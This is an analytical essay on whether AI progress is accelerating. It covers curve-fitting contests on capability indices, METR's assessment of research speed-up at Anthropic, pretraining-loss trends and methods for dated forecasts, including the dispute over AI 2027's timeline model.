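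Chollet's numbers don't fit the exponential decline he describes. The second contribution is 61 percent smaller than the first, but the third is only 21 percent smaller than the second. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 grow roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers would achieve about twice as much. If the number of researchers grew exponentially, progress would too, at half the growth rate, until the discoveries ran low.

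In his second step, Chollet assumes that each discovery by a self-improving AI is smaller than the last by a constant factor, so the total is finite and the AI has to stall. Under the square-root rule, however, progress by a fixed staff of researchers has a growth exponent of −1. If AI's research labour rises in proportion to what it has discovered, the exponent is 0, and progress follows a straight line. Chollet's simulation therefore supports his claim that there would be no explosion, but not his claim that the AI would soon stagnate.

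Chollet allows for two exceptions. Progress could be exponential at first if a field has enough big discoveries left, and an AI that received exponentially more computing power could keep advancing linearly or faster. AI developers have had rapidly growing computing power throughout the recent boom, and their algorithms have also improved faster than linearly. Cunningham and colleagues give an estimate that the computing power needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find in AI software are the best answer to Chollet. They fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration, so his conclusion may still be right, but his simulation is weak evidence for it.

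The laws of physics limit growth, but that limit is far off. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that computers on Earth could in principle simulate 10^17 workers, about ten million times the present population. Even if each simulated worker used as much energy as a person does today, there would be room for a thousand to ten thousand times the present population. According to Nordhaus, the energy needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Growth could look vertical for a long time before reaching such limits.

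### Slowing down on purpose

In the earlier example with one-month rounds of AI research, a rule requiring six months between systems would cut the yearly improvement from 4,096-fold to fourfold. The rule would not change the ceiling on progress, but it would give people time to respond.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, urged governments to prepare such measures in advance. They suggest limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, safety conditions for continuing development, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They also propose tools for checking whether companies and countries keep their agreements. They warn that a government could use badly written rules to hold back every company except a favourite.

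Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because it would have to hold across most of the world for decades. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a restricted training run six years later with between 1/256 and 1/23 of the computing power, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller computers. They compare this with Britain's bans on exporting machinery and skilled workers, which smugglers defeated between the 1780s and the 1840s. The comparison is imperfect because those bans aimed to stop technology from spreading abroad, not to slow its development at home.

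A slowdown can also happen without an international agreement. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. How much this slows research depends on which side is right in the dispute over experiments. Blocking data centres slows research if progress needs ever more computing power, but research could still speed up in existing data centres if clever software can replace the missing chips.

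## Testing whether AI progress is speeding up now

AI progress sped up in 2024 despite these constraints, with the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) beginning to rise faster. But people who look for a bend in noisy data can usually find one, and a curve with more adjustable numbers usually fits past data better. A fairer test is to fit several curves to the early data and see which best predicts the later data.

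### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI ran this test on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools.

Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The other three measures work much like Elo ratings, because equal gains multiply the odds of answering a question correctly by the same factor. "Linear" progress in this test therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon or in the odds of a correct answer. The table lists the eight curves, roughly from slowest to fastest.

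| Curve | How the measure rises |
|---|---|
| Linear | By the same amount every year |
| Reasoning split | Along one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | Along one straight line, or two that meet at a date chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented linear | By yearly gains that grow with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | By yearly gains that grow by the same amount each year |
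| Power law | In proportion to a power of time above 1 |
| Exponential | By yearly gains that grow by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | To infinity at a finite date |

For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the scores of models released by June 2024 and used it to predict later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out. It ranked the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months. It also checked whether leaving out a single model would change which curve ranked first. Epoch AI repeated the comparison with the data prepared in four ways, because a company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster.

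Five scores from Epoch AI's index are enough for a small version of the test.

| Model | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

A line from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises 5 points a year. Extended to November 2025, it predicts a score of 137, which is 17 points too low. A line from o1-preview to GPT-5, both reasoning models, rises 16 points a year and predicts 154.6, which is only 0.6 too high. GPT-3.5's score is uncertain, with a range of 104 to 122, but even at 104, the early line would still be 8 points too low.

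The full comparison gave a similar result. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and the pair of separate lines predicted all three best. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions.

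The winning curve benefited from hindsight. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so a forecaster in June of that year would not have known to draw a second line. Epoch AI points out that reasoning models appeared within a few months of two other changes, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. The comparison is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than of why it did.

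It is also a poor test for a vertical asymptote. If the time horizon itself grew hyperbolically, its logarithm would rise to infinity more gently than the hyperbola in the comparison, and none of the eight curves has that shape. The measures that sped up also consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. WeirdML is the one measure that recent training has not targeted, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might not show a change even if one occurred.

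### A steeper line is still a line

Suppose the ECI had been rising 8 points a year and then began to rise 16. If each point takes software that is about 15 percent more efficient, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, efficiency went from tripling every year to growing about ninefold. Its doubling time fell from about seven and a half months to less than four. If the doubling time then stays constant, growth is again exponential, at a higher rate.

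If acceleration continued, the slope would keep rising, perhaps to 32 points in the third year and 64 in the fourth. If progress had sped up only once, the slope would stay at 16 points a year. In either case the index would have gained 24 points after two years, but after four it would have gained 120 points with continued acceleration and 56 without it. Two slopes can therefore show that progress sped up once, but showing that it is still speeding up requires a third, steeper slope.

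Estimates of time horizons show one large increase in the pace of growth, followed by steady growth at the new pace. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revised estimates that METR published in early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* had expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but it had not slowed by November.

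The three readings are only roughly comparable, because METR has changed its tasks. In spring 2026 the longest task took a person 30 hours, and the best models were close to that limit. The writer Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of about 40 hours, too long for the test to measure.

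On METR's new and harder tasks, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. The best models' time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so it doubled 4.75 times in 20 months, or once every 4.2 months. If it had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached 47 hours. The difference may come from the harder tasks rather than from slower progress, but it is a reason not to treat 3.6 months as exact.

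### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A company can use a new model for research months before releasing it, so if AI is speeding up AI research, the first signs should appear inside the companies. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

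The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the nineteen months before it.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
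| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making almost two years of progress at that earlier pace in one year. The confidence interval excludes a steady pace, but it covers only the uncertainty within one method. Other reasonable methods give figures as low as 1.1, which is barely an acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

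METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Either way, 1.4 is the better guide to the pace of the whole industry, because 1.9 describes one company that has recently been catching up and taking the lead.

Much of the dispute concerns Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. On Anthropic's index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Anthropic estimated that the new pace was 1.86 times the old one if the slope changed at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it changed one model later, at Opus 4.6. Because so few models came after the break, moving it by one model can more than double the estimated acceleration.

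Todd thought at the time Mythos was probably a fluke or the product of an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times as large, and a company can't keep enlarging its models that fast. Todd said one thing to watch was whether the next one or two big releases would also be ahead of the trend.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but argues that METR's data on unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. A jump followed by a steeper slope seems the most reasonable reading of the public data. A larger model can explain the jump but not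 the steeper slope after it.

### One speed-up or two?

Some of that steeper slope may come from the 2024 reasoning speed-up reaching Anthropic late. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that now includes comments on METR's assessment, separates the ECI record by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and OpenAI led the field for a while. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, whereas two speed-ups across the whole frontier would have made progress four times as fast as at first.

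This is a serious alternative to the feedback loop explanation. Nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to AI agents doing research, because agents weren't good enough yet. If the same change in training methods produced both speed-ups, Anthropic's new pace would be another one-off change. The figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account better than a second industry-wide doubling would.

METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it guesses that AI is now responsible for most of the faster pace, perhaps about 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

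Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could not describe estimates of algorithmic progress or details of bottlenecks, among other things. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to combine it. The people who arrived at the 80 percent saw more evidence than their critics did, but outsiders cannot tell how well the figure would stand up to nostalgebraist's objection.

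In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97, just below that threshold, from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so 1.97 can't be reliably distinguished from 2. A separate review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but considers it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

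### From doubled progress to a tenfold gain in labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers more than twice as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimates how much more productive they would need to be. Every step of the calculation depends on an assumption.

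Cotra's first step is the claim that overall progress has doubled. She starts from METR's estimate and assumes that the score on Anthropic's index measures the capability that matters, and that AI caused most of the change.

**Step 2: software progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast.** Cotra treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If compute grows at its old pace, software has to provide all the extra growth. Suppose compute and software each used to contribute 10 units of growth a year, for a total of 20. To double the total to 40 with compute still at 10, software has to contribute 30, three times as much as before. If compute had contributed only a third of the growth, software would need to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

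**Step 3: research labour must have risen 4- to 9-fold.** Software progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on research labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, with progress proportional to the square root of each. A 2- to 3-fold speedup from labour alone therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

**Step 4: the gain today must be larger, perhaps 10-fold.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and computing power together used to grow fast enough to make up for the loss of easy ideas. Hiring hasn't sped up, so AI has to supply a growing amount of labour just to sustain the new pace.

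The table shows the results of repeating steps 2 and 3 for several values of the overall speed-up. It leaves out the extra labour in step 4 and doesn't widen the range in step 2.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1- to 2.6-fold |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6- to 3.2-fold |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6- to 9-fold |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16- to 25-fold |

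METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress thus becomes a range of about 2 to 25 for labour. The equal weights assumed in step 3 affect the result almost as much. If labour counted for two-thirds, software progress at 2 to 3 times its old pace would require about 3 to 5 times as much labour. If it counted for one-third, the same progress would require 8 to 27 times as much. Tenfold is a plausible central estimate, but the uncertainty around it is wide.

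Cotra notes that staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about 12-fold, which is surprisingly close. These reports are weak evidence, because software engineers in an earlier METR study, which Todd recalls, greatly overestimated how much faster AI made them. When researchers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos in the spring, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that the real gain was about 1.6-fold, enough to make progress about 1.2 times as fast.

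Other evidence, mostly from earlier in the year, suggests two- or threefold gains. In July, METR (2026) examined what an eightfold increase in code output at Anthropic would imply. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a formula like Cotra's gives a gain of √8, or 2.8-fold, in their total output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and it leaves out AI's help with other work. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about 3 times as fast, depending on the question. They too may have overestimated. These figures don't rule out a tenfold gain by October, but it would have had to come quickly.

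### What the speed-up means for the feedback loop

Tom Davidson, whose estimates of λ/β were slightly above the threshold for an explosion, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that he now thinks AI will take over AI research much sooner than he had expected. He is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. He divides the loop into three links and asks what METR's findings imply for each.

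The first link runs from better AI to more research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the index seems to have produced a large rise in labour. The second link runs from labour to total research effort. Some economists had argued that extra labour would achieve little without more computing power for experiments, but it has achieved a lot if Cotra is right that software progress is already two to three times as fast. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 would have capped software progress at twice its old pace, so the true value is probably higher. The evidence so far is still consistent with a value of 0.67, which would cap it at four times.

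The third link runs from research effort to better AI. Davidson thinks this link is only a little stronger than he had believed. He adds that people who doubt AI caused the speed-up should revise their view of this link the most, since they have to explain why a given amount of research produces more progress than it used to. Nostalgebraist's explanation would be that reinforcement learning made new, easy improvements possible, in which case progress could slow again when those improvements run out.

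Davidson concludes that further acceleration "still could go either way". A steady pace wouldn't settle the matter, because of Cotra's fourth step. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research input and efficiency both tripled each year. If so, doubling the pace of efficiency gains would require research input to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. Steady progress at the new, faster pace would therefore mean that the loop was already contributing a great deal, although not enough to make progress keep accelerating.

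### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmarks become less useful for measuring progress as models approach perfect scores. Pretraining loss is less affected by this problem. It measures how badly a base model, which has learned from text but had no further training, predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's models have a loss of about 0.9 on the company's own code. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, that is equivalent to choosing each token from about two and a half equally likely candidates.

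In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the effective number of candidates for the next token shrank by about 2 percent a year at first and about 14 percent a year afterward. Standard scaling laws suggest that the decline should slow, because each further reduction in loss should take more computing power than the last.

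The steeper line covers only about nine months, and the measurement has weaknesses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which can change the loss even if the model stays the same. There is also little test data, and Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

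Even if the measurements are right, OpenAI may only have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was widely known to have spent two years failing to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The loss began to fall quickly around then. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied two years of saved-up improvements and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit.

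On the fitted lines, the loss fell by about 0.04 in the two years before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the nine months after. If OpenAI had made the same gains evenly over the whole period, the loss would have fallen by about 0.06 a year, with no break. The data also fit a stall, since Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The sevenfold figure compares a rapid recovery with an unusually slow period, so it is a poor estimate of how much faster research is going. If gw is right, the fall should slow once the saved-up improvements run out.

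Evidence from a second company could help distinguish a recovery at OpenAI from a wider acceleration. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents as a reply to Pachocki. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that the curve starts with the first Claude model in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models, and that the last of these, from November 2026, has a much lower loss. OpenAI's earlier training failures can't explain a drop at Anthropic. But one model is little evidence of a new trend, as was also true of Mythos in April.

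机器之心 also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations, and many with far fewer. This supports METR's view that better methods, rather than faster growth in training compute, explain Anthropic's recent pace.

### Why loss and benchmarks disagree

Losses are hard to compare between companies because each company tests its models on its own code. Only the slopes are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Even within one company, a lower loss doesn't always mean a more capable model. The table gives oaoage's figures for four OpenAI models.

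| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't affect the loss. Three Claude Sonnet models, from 3.5 to 3.7, also have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

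A single measure can therefore miss a speed-up or exaggerate one. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's loss was almost flat, even though reasoning models were improving rapidly. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly, but the ECI and METR's capability index, the MCI, stayed on trend.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises an explanation that three METR researchers proposed on December 5. They suggested that the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures arises because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a benchmark score also depends on how well the model uses a long chain of reasoning. If two models predict text equally well, the one that makes better use of extra tokens will score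 higher.

The benchmark trends may have stayed straight because the main source of gains changed. Until 2025, models may have improved mainly by using more tokens well, and in 2026 better pretraining may have taken over. Total gains could then rise steadily while the gains from pretraining accelerated, much as a series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than its usual reports. For now, the unbroken benchmark trends are better evidence about the overall pace than the sudden fall in loss.

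### Work inside the companies

All these measures either test how well a model predicts text or use tasks with clear instructions and a definite way to judge success, both of which most jobs lack. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks therefore greatly exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He compares them with new data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work.

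Naam used ECI scores to estimate the length of task that each company's models should complete 80 percent of the time on METR's test. His estimates were 33 times the figure OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's. He also estimated that the best model available on September 1 would have an 80 percent time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that AI could reliably complete real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

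A gap this large matters for judging what AI can do today, but it doesn't by itself affect the growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if a real-work time horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would be about 18 months behind the benchmark and grow at the same rate. Even a factor of 133 would put it only about 25 months behind.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the time horizon for work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend. If that continued, the time horizon would take longer to double on real work than on benchmarks, and the delay would keep growing. This is the best evidence against treating the benchmark trend as a measure of AI's general usefulness, because it comes from work that people needed done.

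The evidence covers only four months, though, and the comparison depends on converting ECI scores into time horizons. Employees may also give harder work to better models, which would keep the success rate down even as the models improved. Repeating a fixed set of tasks with each new model would avoid this problem, but those tasks would become another benchmark. Naam's comparison includes little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. It therefore can't show whether the faster progress METR found there has carried over to ordinary work.

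## Making a dated forecast when growth may be accelerating

We can't tell from four months of data from inside OpenAI whether AI progress will speed up, hold steady or slow down, but anyone planning a law, a budget or a career still needs dates. A forecaster can choose a threshold that matters, write down several curves, weight each by the evidence and mechanism behind it, report a range of dates, and name in advance the observation that would change the weights. This is safer than reading a single date off the curve that fits best.

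### One work-year and a thousand

A forecast can start from METR's November figures, a time horizon of 27 hours that doubles about every 3.6 months. The forecaster then has to say which time horizon matters. One option is 2,000 hours, or one work-year. An AI system at that level could complete half of the test's tasks that would take a skilled person a year. Another option is a thousand work-years, the amount of labor it takes to build some of today's large software systems.

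The threshold has to be exact enough to check later. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting "powerful AI" at all, but says it would have been better if the company had defined the term more precisely and made intermediate predictions.

Going from 27 hours to one work-year takes 6.2 doublings, and going from 27 hours to a thousand work-years takes 16.2. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take 3.6 × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r) months. The table counts from late November 2026.

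| Threshold | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year | 17 months (April 2028) | 22 months (October 2028) | 29 months (April 2029) |
| A thousand work-years | 29 months (May 2029) | 58 months (September 2031) | 132 months (November 2037) |

The three curves reach the nearer threshold within a year of each other, but their dates for the farther one span more than eight years. Someone who cares only about one work-year can therefore check the starting figures rather than debate acceleration.

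The kind of work matters more for that threshold than the choice of curve. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. The forecaster had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, time horizons are a third to a half as long as on METR's. If those ratios still hold and the doubling time stays constant, time horizons would reach one work-year in about 7 months on the easily checked tasks and in 26 to 28 months on the companies' own tasks.

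The next step is to assign a weight to each scenario. METR's doubling time shortened around 2024 but has been roughly steady since, which favours equal doublings. AI that speeds up AI research would shorten the doublings, while harder problems and scarce computing power would lengthen them. A forecaster might give 30 percent to shorter doublings, 40 percent to equal ones, 20 percent to longer ones, and 10 percent to an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, which reaches neither threshold. Other people can reasonably choose different weights, and writing the numbers down lets them see where they disagree.

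With these weights, the chance of reaching one work-year is 30 percent by April 2028, 70 percent by October 2028 and 90 percent by April 2029. The chance of reaching a thousand work-years is 30 percent by May 2029, 70 percent by September 2031 and 90 percent by November 2037. A full forecast would smooth out these steps in probability, because the starting level and doubling time are uncertain too.

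Averaging the dates would be a mistake. Leaving out the S-curve, the weighted average date for reaching a thousand work-years is April 2032. None of the curves reaches that level then, and a plan built around that date would be almost three years late if each doubling takes less time than the last.

### When the curves separate

The last step is to work out which observation would change the weights and when it could arrive. The next table gives the time horizon in hours that each curve predicts.

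| Months from November 2026 | 10% shorter | Equal | 10% longer | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90 | 86 | 83 | 81 |
| 12 | 390 | 270 | 220 | 220 |
| 18 | 2,600 | 860 | 520 | 470 |
| 24 | 37,000 | 2,700 | 1,100 | 740 |

No benchmark could distinguish the curves at six months. Even at 18 months, the curve with a lengthening doubling time and no ceiling is only about 10 percent above the S-curve.

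To update the weights, the forecaster multiplies each one by how likely the new reading was under its curve, then rescales them to add up to 100 percent. Suppose a typical reading is off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. A reading of 350 hours after a year would raise the weight on shorter doublings only from 30 to 38 percent. A reading of 2,000 hours after 18 months would raise it from 30 to 84 percent.

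But by then AI would already have reached one work-year. The date when it does so is therefore the best evidence about when it will reach a thousand. If AI reaches one work-year in spring 2028, the forecast for a thousand should move towards 2029, and if it takes until spring 2029, towards the late 2030s.

### How errors grow with distance

Forecasts of ordinary technologies also get worse quickly with distance. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 products, from transistors to beer. They made forecasts from past dates by assuming that the average change in cost over the previous five years would continue. They then compared more than 6,000 of these forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead, with what happened.

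In the simplest version of their model, the squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is how many years ahead the forecast reaches and m is how many yearly changes the forecaster used. The first term comes from new shocks, which pile up over time. The second comes from misjudging the trend itself, an error that grows with every year the forecaster extends the line. With five years of data, the typical error is about 3 times as large for a five-year forecast as for a one-year forecast, and about 9 times as large for a twenty-year forecast. In practice good and bad years tend to cluster, which roughly doubled the squared errors.

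The second term becomes larger than the first when a forecast covers a longer period than the record it is based on. The faster trend in time horizons is less than three years old, so the second term is already the larger one for any forecast beyond about 2029.

Farmer and Lafond also found that costs are harder to predict for technologies that improve faster. In their data, the random yearly variation is roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. A technology that improves twice as fast therefore has nearly twice the error in its forecast cost. But its cost also falls twice as fast, so the error in the forecast date for reaching a given cost is about the same.

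Their forecast for solar panel prices shows how wide an honest range can be, even with 33 years of data and a clear trend. The price had fallen about 10 percent a year, to $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their formula gives a central estimate of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95 percent range from 2 cents to $1.20. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 percent.

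These results apply only to technologies that are known to have improved. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. For the rest, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress slightly. This record gives no reason to expect progress in a typical technology to accelerate, though that sometimes happens. A forecaster who puts a large weight on doubling times getting shorter needs evidence specific to AI.

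### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 a small forecasting group published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of the models behind it projected the growth of METR's time horizon until AI became a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. AI could then complete 15-minute tasks 80 percent of the time, and the model started from that length and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave nearly half its weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

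The physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this curve reaches infinity after the first doubling time divided by 0.1, or 45 months, wherever it starts. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had set the threshold for a superhuman coder at ten years of work. The curve reaches that threshold in 37 months if it starts from 15 minutes, and in 45 months if it starts from 15 nanoseconds, a level 60 billion times lower. If every doubling took as long as the first, the lower start would have added more than 13 years.

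When a Reddit user put 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation, which also included slower curves, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026. The forecast hardly changed when AI became 60 billion times worse, so it depends very little on how good AI is.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replied that a forecast with a lower starting level should not keep the same doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a weaker system's next doubling should take longer. Under that rule, a system with a 15-nanosecond time horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling, and its time horizon would take more than 160 years to become infinite. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example.

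It does not answer titotal's broader objection that the data can't determine the 10 percent. If each doubling were 5 percent shorter than the last, infinity would be 90 months away instead of 45, and at 20 percent it would be less than 23. The original model treated the 10 percent as certain. titotal also fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The fits were almost identical, but by 2030 one curve reached infinity and the other predicted a time horizon of a few months.

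The forecasters gave two reasons for expecting doubling times to shorten. First, an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. Second, long projects depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that has learned to manage a one-year project has most of what it needs for a two-year one. Both reasons are plausible, but we can't infer from either when the shortening begins. Lifland estimated from his own coding experience that each doubling is about 7 percent easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30 percent easier between weeks and years, though he called this weak evidence.

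One bug that titotal found had made the forecast date about nine months too early. With all the corrections, including some from another critic, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. AI Futures Project defended publishing such models because the alternative is "vibes". That is fair, since readers can find errors in a published model that they couldn't find in a hunch.

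### The November 2026 revision

New evidence then moved the forecasts earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers, partly because disagreement about shortening doubling times could lead to "vastly different predictions".

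The largest change came after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50 percent chance of reaching that point before 2029.

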